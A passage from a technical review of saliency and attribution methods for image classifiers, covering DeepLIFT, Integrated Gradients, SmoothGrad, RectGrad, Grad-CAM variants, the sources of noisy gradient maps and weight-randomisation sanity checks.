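Now suppose that the network has only ReLUs, no biases, and a reference of zeros. A weighted sum of zeros with no bias is zero, and so is its ReLU, so every unit in every layer has a reference activation of zero. The expression above becomes ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. That is exactly the ReLU's derivative. All the multipliers are therefore ordinary gradients, and the contribution of each input is

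C(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

The argument also applies from a hidden layer upwards. If the head has no biases and the layer's reference is zero, DeepLIFT gives gradient × activation, and summing this over the channels gives the HiResCAM map.

DeepLIFT has no saturation to correct in such a network. Doubling the input doubles every activation and the logit, so the logit cannot flatten out between zero and the actual input. The earlier example saturates only because of its biases. VGG16 has biases, and many users choose a reference other than zeros, so DeepLIFT and gradient × input can produce different maps in practice. A test of gradient × input on a network like VGG16 is therefore only indirect evidence about DeepLIFT.

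### Equivalent networks with different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it, and so does Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT does not, as they show with these two networks:

F = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

G = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

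The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are zero there. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both networks output 1, and with a reference of zeros the Rescale rule gives:

| Network | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| G | 2 | −1 | 1 |

In F, the input of the outer ReLU moves from −1 to 1 while its output moves from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5, which halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In G, the subtraction of 1 affects only x₁, reducing its contribution from 3 to 2, and the outer ReLU leaves the result unchanged. The attributions differ because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite differences.

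A network that computes F − G outputs zero for every input. DeepLIFT still assigns contributions of −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly sum to zero but are both spurious.

This is a serious objection to pixel maps, because two separately trained networks could compute the same function and receive different explanations. The objection is weaker at a hidden layer, because F and G have different hidden units, and someone who wants to know what those units did should expect different answers. Even so, the scores can depend on how a network is constructed without describing that construction accurately.

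### The impossibility theorem

Some users want to infer from a contribution what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot support this inference in general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** this is summation-to-delta, measured from one reference or from the average output over several.
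- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a user wants to tell apart two possible behaviours of the model near the actual input, such as rising or falling as one feature increases. The user applies any decision rule based on the scores. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, over all models that show it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then

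specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches the bound, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood and that the model class is rich enough to continue either behaviour with straight-line pieces. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

DeepLIFT normally satisfies completeness, but it fails linearity. F − G is a sum of two functions that are always zero, so a linear and complete method would have to score both inputs zero. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover DeepLIFT. However, its proof uses only models that are sums of single-feature functions. If a network computes each function in a separate branch and adds the results, DeepLIFT gives each feature exactly the change in its own branch's output, so the same counterexamples work against DeepLIFT.

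Two networks with a single input show the problem:

P(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

Q(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5)

P and Q both output 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 2, so summation-to-delta forces the contribution of x to be 1 in each case. But near x = 2, increasing x raises P and lowers Q. This difference appears in the gradient, which is 1 for P and −1 for Q, but not in the contribution.

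The theorem does not invalidate the contributions as a record of how the output differs from the reference. It also does not apply to a linear head, which is too simple to satisfy its assumptions. In a linear head, the multiplier is the weight itself and predicts the effect of any change. The theorem shows that having both of the properties in question does not help with this task. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties.

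To test whether the worst-case theorem matters for networks that people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments tested input features such as single pixels, and did not include DeepLIFT or hidden units. To learn how a feature affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model, many times if necessary.

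### Products, attention and normalisation

DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and nonlinearities with one input. They don't cover max pooling, which VGG16 uses to shrink its feature maps. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to handle it, beyond using the gradient. Suppose two activations are 3 and 0 on the image but 1 and 2 on the reference, so their maximum rises from 2 on the reference to 3 on the image. The gradient passes everything to the first activation, which then gets a contribution of 2 even though the maximum changed by only 1.

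Newer networks have more such operations. Attention, the central mechanism of transformers, multiplies features by weights that the network computes from the same image. Layer normalisation divides each activation by a standard deviation that depends on all the activations in its group. Batch normalisation causes no trouble, because after training it applies the same scale and shift to every image.

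Ancona and colleagues show what goes wrong with

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the factors are 2 and 1 and the output is 2. With a reference of zeros, backpropagation multiplies the change in each factor by the actual value of the other, so both inputs receive a contribution of 2. These contributions add up to 4, twice the actual change in the output. Ancona and colleagues advise against this version of DeepLIFT for networks with such products.

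MambaLIFT repairs the rule for products. If y = a·b, then

Δy = b⁰·Δa + a⁰·Δb + Δa·Δb

Kakati and Puhan give the first term to a, the second to b, and half of the last term to each. In the example above, each input receives 1, and the total is correct. They extend the rule to products of three factors and treat layer normalisation as a product of the centred activations and a shared scale.

Kakati and Puhan developed these rules for VMamba, which has no attention. The model processes its feature maps as sequences along rows and columns and carries a running memory from one position to the next. At each step, it multiplies the incoming feature by two other quantities that also depend on the image, and the memory by a third. The rule for products could also apply to a transformer, but they did not test one.

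The totals were correct to within rounding error at all 138 points they checked in the smaller of two VMamba models, but their other experiments confirm that correct totals establish little. Changing the rule for carrying credit through the memory left the total unchanged, yet the new map had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the original. The totals also stayed correct when they deliberately introduced an error in the derivative of one nonlinearity. They detected that error only by comparing the multipliers with ordinary gradients for a tiny difference from the reference.

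Kakati and Puhan then replaced pixels with the mean colour in 1,000 new images. They measured how much further the logit fell, on average over the process, when they replaced the highest-ranked pixels first than when they replaced the lowest-ranked first. For the smaller model, the gap was 4.16 with MambaLIFT, 3.88 with MambaLRP (a rival method for this type of network), 2.54 with Integrated Gradients using the same references, and 0.12 with gradient × input. Most of MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients came from a convolution rule taken from layer-wise relevance propagation. With DeepLIFT's Linear rule instead, the gap on a separate set of images was 2.79, compared with 2.52 for Integrated Gradients. The lead over MambaLRP almost disappeared when they replaced pixels with blurred ones instead of the mean colour.

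Kakati and Puhan checked the hidden scores most directly by resetting one mechanism inside the network to its reference state and comparing the drop in the logit with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to that mechanism. With noise references, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the features entering the memory and −0.11 for the memory itself. Across the whole network, MambaLIFT assigned 30% of the logit difference to the memory. But when they stopped the memory from carrying differences forward, the logit rose on average, by 29% of the logit difference.

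## Why gradients are noisy and attribution maps scatter

Heatmaps made from pixel gradients usually look speckled, with bright pixels next to dark ones and many bright pixels on plain background. DeepLIFT's pixel maps often look similar, while Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs. The speckle comes partly from the function the network learned and partly from how its layers pass gradients backwards. Grad-CAM hides most of it by averaging and enlarging, which would make almost any set of scores look smooth.

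### Small ripples and steep slopes

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added a tiny amount of random noise to a photograph and measured the derivatives at one pixel for images along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The original and the noisy copy looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

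A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but it dominates the derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. More generally, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that differentiation multiplies each component of a function by its frequency, so it amplifies the fastest variations most.

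Frequency in this proof means how rapidly the logit varies as a pixel's value changes, whereas speckle is variation from one pixel to the next within a single map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that rapid variation in the logit produces speckle when the inputs are photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bent at zero, and measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps. Sharper bends gave more speckled maps on all four datasets. In a small convolutional network trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing the ReLU with a softened version cut the average frequency from 0.390 to 0.202.

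### Gradients lose correlation with depth

The function a deep ReLU network computes has far more bends than a shallow network's. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) analyzed how this affects gradients in untrained networks. The gradient at a given input is a sum over the paths through the network whose units are all active, and each path contributes the product of its weights.

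Suppose two inputs each activate half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both. Each unit on a path that is active for the first input then has a one-half chance of being active for the second, so after L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. Because the weights are random, the paths they don't share add nothing to the correlation between the two gradients.

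The correlation decays more slowly in residual networks because each layer has a shortcut around it that is always open. Each layer multiplies the correlation by (1 + 1/2)/2, or 3/4. Batch normalisation slows the decay much further, especially with a small factor β that scales down what each layer adds to the shortcut.

| Untrained network | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
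| Plain | 1/2^L | practically 0 |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | practically 0 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | falls roughly as 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | falls roughly as 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues also computed gradients for networks with a single input, at 256 evenly spaced values. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, where each value is unrelated to the next. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, plain convolutional networks quickly lost the structure in their gradients as depth increased, while residual networks retained it at 50 layers.

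*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) suggests that shattering explains the speckle in attribution maps. Shattering may contribute, but the evidence is indirect. The theory covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The theory also compares gradients at different inputs rather than at neighbouring pixels. When Mehrpanah and colleagues varied the depth of small trained networks, the spatial frequencies of the networks' gradient maps hardly changed.

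### Irrelevant activations pass gradient

A ReLU passes gradient back whenever its input was positive, whether or not the feature it detected matters for the class. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the noise in saliency maps to this. They outlined the objects in 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and switched off hidden activations in random order, either on the object or on the background. Switching off object activations reduced the correct class's lead over the closest competing class more than switching off background activations did. Yet the filters, judged by eye, seemed to respond to background about as readily as to objects.

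Kim and colleagues then followed the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a deep image classifier. Gradients on irrelevant regions could be weak near the output, but they grew as the backward pass multiplied them by the weights of each layer. In a photograph of a cigarette lighter, the map at the pixels highlighted the uniform background. Kim and colleagues say the growth is exponential, but they show it in a series of pictures and don't measure the rate.

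In another test, they pasted the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels into the top left corner of every training image. The patch could not help the network tell the classes apart, and accuracy barely changed, but the gradient maps still highlighted it. They conclude that such maps can be untruthful. But the gradients may have been accurate. Because the patch never varied during training, the network was not trained to ignore changes in it, and altering it might well have moved the logit. The experiment does show that pixels can have large gradients without being evidence for a class.

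### Pooling and stride leave patterns

Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each small window, often 2 × 2. During backpropagation, that position receives the window's entire gradient and the other three receive zero, so even a uniform gradient ends up with zeros scattered through it. Average pooling avoids this by dividing the gradient equally among the four positions.

Strided convolutions, which move their filter two or more positions at a time, create a more regular pattern. A filter three positions wide that moves two at a time covers every second position twice and the rest once, so gradient tends to collect at alternate positions.

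In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the fine detail in a ResNet-50's gradients layer by layer. The amount of detail jumped at each max-pooling operation, and the results were clearly different when they substituted average pooling. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so these patterns come at least partly from the architecture rather than from training. VGG16 behaved in much the same way.

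### When DeepLIFT inherits the noise

DeepLIFT passes credit through a convolution using the same weights as the gradient, so it inherits the stride pattern in full. If the software falls back on the gradient for max pooling, DeepLIFT inherits the holes too. Any improvement has to come from the nonlinearities, where the Rescale rule uses a finite difference instead of a derivative. For a single ReLU with input z, the multipliers are:

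| z on the image | Gradient | Rescale, reference z⁰ = 0 | Rescale, reference z⁰ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

When a ReLU unit's reference input is −1, its DeepLIFT multiplier rises gradually from zero as the unit's input passes the threshold. A unit close to the threshold therefore adds little noise, even though its derivative flips between 0 and 1 with slight changes in the image. When the reference input is zero, the multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 just as the gradient does. This happens at every unit in a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero reference image, where DeepLIFT equals gradient × input and is just as noisy.

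The two methods also agree whenever z and z⁰ have the same sign, with a multiplier of 1 if both are positive and 0 if both are negative. Under Balduzzi and colleagues' assumption about pairs of inputs, this happens in half of all units, so even with a well-chosen reference, many units still have the same 0-or-1 multiplier as the gradient.

Finite differences work best when the ripple lies within a single nonlinearity. If one hidden unit computed x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the Rescale multiplier from a reference of 0 to an input of 1 would be within 0.01 of 1, while the derivative could be as large as 11. But ripples in a real network usually come from many ReLUs acting together. DeepLIFT takes a separate difference at each ReLU, so the ripple may not average out.

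Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the average spatial frequency of maps from several methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The values are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
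| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.254 | 0.224 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.133 | 0.181 |

DeepLIFT's maps were about as speckled as the raw gradient's in all three networks. The paper prints Grad-CAM's ResNet-50 value as 1.133, but the difference of 0.130 from the raw gradient's value implies that it should be 0.133.

An attribution map can be more selective without looking any smoother. In the test with the random patch, Kim and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave the patch very little credit, while the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave it a substantial amount.

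### Why Grad-CAM looks smooth

Grad-CAM starts near the output, so its gradients skip most of the layers that create speckle. It then averages each channel's gradient over all positions. Suppose that the layer has 7 × 7 positions and the gradient at each one is a common value plus independent noise with standard deviation s. The average of the 49 gradients keeps the common value and has noise of

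s/√49 = s/7

Gradients at different positions are rarely independent, so averaging them removes less noise than it would if they were. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of 2.9 instead of 7. At the layer before global average pooling in a ResNet, the gradients within a channel are identical, so averaging removes no noise.

Any noise left in a coefficient rescales a whole feature map. It can brighten or dim entire regions of the heatmap, or move the brightest spot from one object to another, but it can't produce speckle.

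The rest of the smoothness comes from enlarging the map. Stretching a 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels spreads each cell over 32 × 32 pixels, and interpolation blends the borders. The heatmap has 50,176 pixels but only 49 independent values. A 7 × 7 grid of random numbers enlarged in the same way also produces smooth blobs, so a smooth map is not evidence of faithfulness.

### Is the scatter an error?

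Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the scattered pixels were noise or accurately showed how the network classifies. Later work has supported both views.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the scatter is real. When they softened the ReLUs, the gradient maps became smoother, which suggests that the scatter came from sharp changes in the function itself. In the main comparison they stopped training at a fixed accuracy, but when they let the networks train fully, those with softer ReLUs reached lower validation accuracy. Some of the sharp changes therefore seem useful for classification, although the researchers note that standard ReLU networks also benefit from better-established ways of initialising the weights.

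They then treat smoothing as a loss of faithfulness. Their "explanation gap" is the difference in average frequency between a method's map and the raw gradient, and Grad-CAM had the largest gap on the two ImageNet models. This measure uses the gradient as the ground truth, so the gradient scores zero by definition. It also ignores where the highlights are. Turning a gradient map upside down makes it obviously wrong but doesn't change its average frequency, so it would still score zero. Grad-CAM's large gap confirms that its maps are smooth but is little evidence of whether they are right.

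Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's fine detail helps predict the network's behaviour. They changed the input slightly and compared the new output with a prediction from the gradient. Removing the gradient's high frequencies barely increased the error, whereas replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise increased it more. They conclude that the fine detail carries no information. But the result depends on how the input is changed. Brightening the whole image evenly tests only the average gradient, while altering a single pixel tests fine and coarse detail equally.

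Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the change being considered. At x = 0, the derivative of x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is 11. This derivative is correct, and it predicts the effect of a step of 0.0001 almost perfectly, but it overstates the effect of a step of 1 about elevenfold. Scattered gradients are therefore useful for studying tiny perturbations, such as those that fool a classifier without changing how the image looks. They are a poor guide to what a feature contributed over its full range, which DeepLIFT is meant to measure.

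### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad computes the gradient on n copies of the image, each with its own random noise εᵢ of standard deviation σ, and takes the mean:

M(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients, but they had no quantitative test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with noise of 5–20% and about 50 copies.

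Each copy requires one backward pass. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Averaging 50 copies therefore cuts the error about sevenfold, and halving it again would take 200 copies.

Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad with unlimited copies gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original network's average output over noisy versions of x. SmoothGrad therefore faithfully describes a function slightly different from the original network, and the noise level determines how different. In the ripple example, noise of 0.0001 leaves the ripple almost intact, while noise of 0.01 removes it. Goh and colleagues likewise explain that SmoothGrad fails at low noise because the copies have to reach many different linear pieces of the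 function before their gradients cancel.

Changing the noise level can also reverse the ranking of two features. Take

f = x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000·x₂)

at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Without noise, the derivatives are 1 and 10, so x₂ seems far more important. With noise of 0.01, they are 1 and practically 0. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that such contradictions can occur in a variant that averages squared gradients, and they warn against choosing the noise level by how sensible the map looks. Large amounts of noise cause another problem, which *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists among the method's known weaknesses. The noisy copies no longer resemble the training data, so the network's response to them may not be informative.

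Smoother maps are not always better at finding important pixels. Goh and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a DenseNet-121 with random-noise references and measured the variation between neighbouring pixels. Averaging over five references instead of one lowered this variation from 1.62 to 1.52. They also replaced the highest-ranked regions with random pixels and scored how well the network held up, with a lower score meaning a better ranking. This score barely changed, from 21.51 with one reference to 21.54 with five.

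Newer methods try to remove the noise more selectively or with less computation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that averaging along a path removes only part of the noise, and reweights the gradients at each step according to their squared size. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a formula to soften the on-off switching inside the network, which avoids repeated passes through it.

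### Blocking weak units

Kim and colleagues propose RectGrad to reduce noise accumulation. At every ReLU, RectGrad multiplies the activation by the incoming gradient and passes the gradient further back only if the product exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the products in that layer, usually the 98th, so only about 2% of units pass a gradient back.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 by replacing pixels with a constant value and retraining the network. In one version they replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured the remaining accuracy. In the other they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels and measured the shortfall in accuracy. Lower is better in both:

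| Ranking | Accuracy without the highest-ranked pixels | Shortfall without the lowest-ranked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Raw gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Gradient × input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

SmoothGrad produced cleaner maps but did barely better, if at all, than a random ranking. RectGrad came first in both tests, and DeepLIFT came second in the test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels. However, the researchers thresholded the other methods' maps to make them about as sparse as RectGrad's, which may have erased part of their rankings.

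RectGrad's main drawback is that the user decides, by setting a threshold, how much of the image counts as relevant. For a photograph of a butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles highlighted the insect together with flowers or grass, while those above the 95th highlighted mainly the spots on its wings. RectGrad's clean maps also depend surprisingly little on the network's later layers.

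### Filtering out high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues remove the fine detail from the gradient with a low-pass filter, in a method they call FORGrad. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method. Their main score is the result of the test that restores pixels minus the result of the test that removes them. Higher is better. On ResNet-50 they report:

| Method | Score | Score with filter | Seconds per 100 images, unfiltered |
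|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not tested | 5.24 |

The filter adds almost no time and improves the raw gradient more than SmoothGrad does, even though SmoothGrad takes about sixty times as much computation. Filtering the gradient also helped more than filtering the finished map. The benefit was smaller on a vision transformer, which is consistent with the methods' similar frequencies on ViT-B/16.

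But the researchers chose each cut-off to maximise this same score, using separate images. This guards against overfitting to particular photographs but not against a bias in the score. A second measure, which checks whether the map predicts the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed. The raw gradient's score went from 0.40 to 0.39. The researchers attribute this to the second measure favouring high frequencies. If so, each measure favours a certain kind of map, and neither can be used to tell whether the discarded detail was noise. They did not test DeepLIFT, so the result for gradient × input is the closest available evidence.

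### Smoothing Grad-CAM's coefficients

Grad-CAM's gradients can also be noisy or saturated. In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) replace the single gradient with an average over many points. They draw reference images from a dataset, add noise, and compute derivatives at random points between each reference and the actual image. They then multiply each derivative by a difference in activation, much as in Integrated Gradients. The averages become the channel coefficients, and the rest of Grad-CAM stays the same.

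They scored the maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by restoring and removing pixels, and on 500 photographs of zebras and stop signs by the share of the map that fell on the object:

| Network | Pixel score, Grad-CAM | Pixel score, Expected Grad-CAM | Share on object, Grad-CAM | Share on object, Expected Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
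| AlexNet | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The new method took 0.115 seconds per image on VGG16, about 19 times as long as Grad-CAM's 0.006 seconds. It still gives each channel one coefficient for all positions, so it cannot correct errors that arise when the head treats positions differently.

The gain on ResNet-50 is tiny, as expected, because Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU is already exact at the layer that feeds the pooling. Multiplying by activation differences still changes the coefficients, so a higher pixel score at that layer would come from moving the map away from the network's actual calculation.

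## Tests that randomise the network's weights

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers should change any map that explains what the network did. Grad-CAM does well on these tests and DeepLIFT does fairly well, while several methods with much cleaner pixel maps fail.

### The original tests

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In the cascading test, they randomised the output layer's weights and recomputed the map for the same image and class. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. In the layer-by-layer test, they randomised one layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, which shows whether the map depends on that layer.

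The test with shuffled labels compares the maps of a network trained on those labels with the maps of a network trained on the correct ones. The first network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

They measured the similarity of two maps in three ways:

- **Rank correlation** compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, either with the signs of the scores or with absolute values.
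- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and equals 1 for identical maps.
- **HOG similarity** records the directions of the edges in each part of a map (a histogram of oriented gradients) and correlates the two records.

The networks were Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller ones trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but also blocks negative gradients at every ReLU. This gives crisp outlines of objects, but the outlines hardly changed when the later layers were randomised.

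*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that part of this result came from a programming error, which kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were also randomised. After the correction, randomising the last fully connected layer of VGG16 still left Guided Backpropagation's map unchanged, so the main finding held.

Grad-CAM was almost certain to pass the weight-randomisation test. With a linear head, its coefficients are proportional to the class weights, so random class weights produce a random mixture of the same feature maps.

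### Why some maps ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule, including DeepLIFT, RectGrad and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They ran the tests on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images.

One of their tests leaves the weights unchanged and uses SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. For most of the modified rules, the two maps were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For one image, the absolute differences between VGG16's LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, added up to 0.000371 over the whole image. The remaining methods, including DeepLIFT, had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8.

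The methods split into the same two groups in the cascading test. RectGrad failed, along with Guided Backpropagation and most versions of LRP, although it had ranked first in its developers' pixel-replacement tests. The only methods with modified rules that passed were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient × input on these networks.

The reason is easiest to see in the version of LRP that uses only positive contributions. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that raised its input, in proportion to how much each one raised it. The fractions for a layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the map is

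r = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

where v is the relevance at the top and Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the image.

Suppose that every layer has two units, A and B. A passes 80% of its relevance to the A below and 20% to the B below, while B passes 30% to A and 70% to B. The table gives the share of relevance that ends up at A:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
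| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.613 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

After ten layers, the starting point of the relevance makes practically no difference to the map. The later layers determine that starting point, so they no longer influence the map.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for an endless sequence of non-negative matrices that settles towards a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The product then tends to a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = c·γᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Applying it to any v gives

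C·v = (γᵀv)·c

The term in brackets is a single number, so v can change the size or sign of the result but not its pattern. Rescaling the map for display then removes any difference in size. Each new column of the product is a non-negative combination of the previous product's columns, so it lies inside the cone they span. This cone narrows with every layer.

Negative entries can prevent this. The columns of

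M = [1 −1; 1 1]

are at right angles, and they stay at right angles however many times one multiplies M by itself. Ordinary gradients pass through weights of both signs, which is why gradient × input does not have the problem.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with matrices shaped like VGG16's layers, the product of random non-negative matrices converged to one direction, within numerical precision, after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this down because relevance passes only between neighbouring positions. But the grid in ResNet-50's last block has only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across most of it.

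To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and send both backwards using the method's own rule. At each earlier layer, they compute the cosine similarity of the two results, a and b:

s = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction and differ at most in scale. For convolutional layers, the value is computed separately at each position. Five random vectors for each of the 200 images gave 1,000 runs.

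Most of the modified rules reached at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for the version of LRP that uses only positive contributions was above 0.999999. DeepLIFT and the version of LRP equivalent to gradient × input did not converge. Another version of LRP, which gives negative contributions almost as much weight as positive ones, converged less on VGG16 but produced noisier maps.

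### Why DeepLIFT escapes

The DeepLIFT software that Sixt and colleagues used keeps positive and negative relevance in separate accounts, r⁺ and r⁻. A negative weight moves relevance from one account to the other. For units whose activation is above its reference value, the positive account one layer down is

r⁺ = W⁺ᵀ·r⁺ + W⁻ᵀ·r⁻

where W⁺ and W⁻ contain the positive and negative weights, and the terms on the right come from the layer above. A matching rule updates the negative account. The two accounts therefore keep feeding into each other, and the signs of the later layers' weights continue to affect the result.

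This mixing was removed to test whether it was the cause. In the altered version, positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. Each kind of relevance then passes through a chain of matrices with entries of one sign, so the theorem predicts convergence. The altered DeepLIFT did converge, and was among the fastest methods to do so. Numerical problems spoiled its values in the first layers of ResNet-50, but the result elsewhere is convincing because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ only in this step.

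Sixt and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but they correctly argue that it cannot have this problem because it uses the ordinary gradient. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM also normally works at the last convolutional layer, which leaves hardly any chain of layers to converge.

They also examined a popular repair for LRP, which uses the version equivalent to gradient × input in the fully connected layers and the convergent rule only in the convolutional ones. On VGG16, the repaired maps did change when the weights were randomised, but changes to the later layers only brightened or dimmed whole regions and left the fine detail within them the same. The similarity scores improved, but a user could still learn nothing about the later layers from that detail. On ResNet-50, the repair did not solve the problem even at the level of regions.

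### Criticisms and repairs

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the original results depend too much on the tasks. In an MNIST image, only the strokes of the digit vary. A trained network and a random one both have to respond to the strokes, so their maps might look alike even if both were faithful. Yona and Greenfeld built simple tasks and concluded that some of the reported failures were artefacts of the original ones.

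This objection is a good reason to distrust a failure on MNIST, but it is a much weaker defence of the methods that converge. The test with random relevance vectors examines the backward rule directly, without comparing a trained network with a random one. The test with a randomly chosen class uses a single trained network, whose logits for a cat and a dog are different functions of the image.

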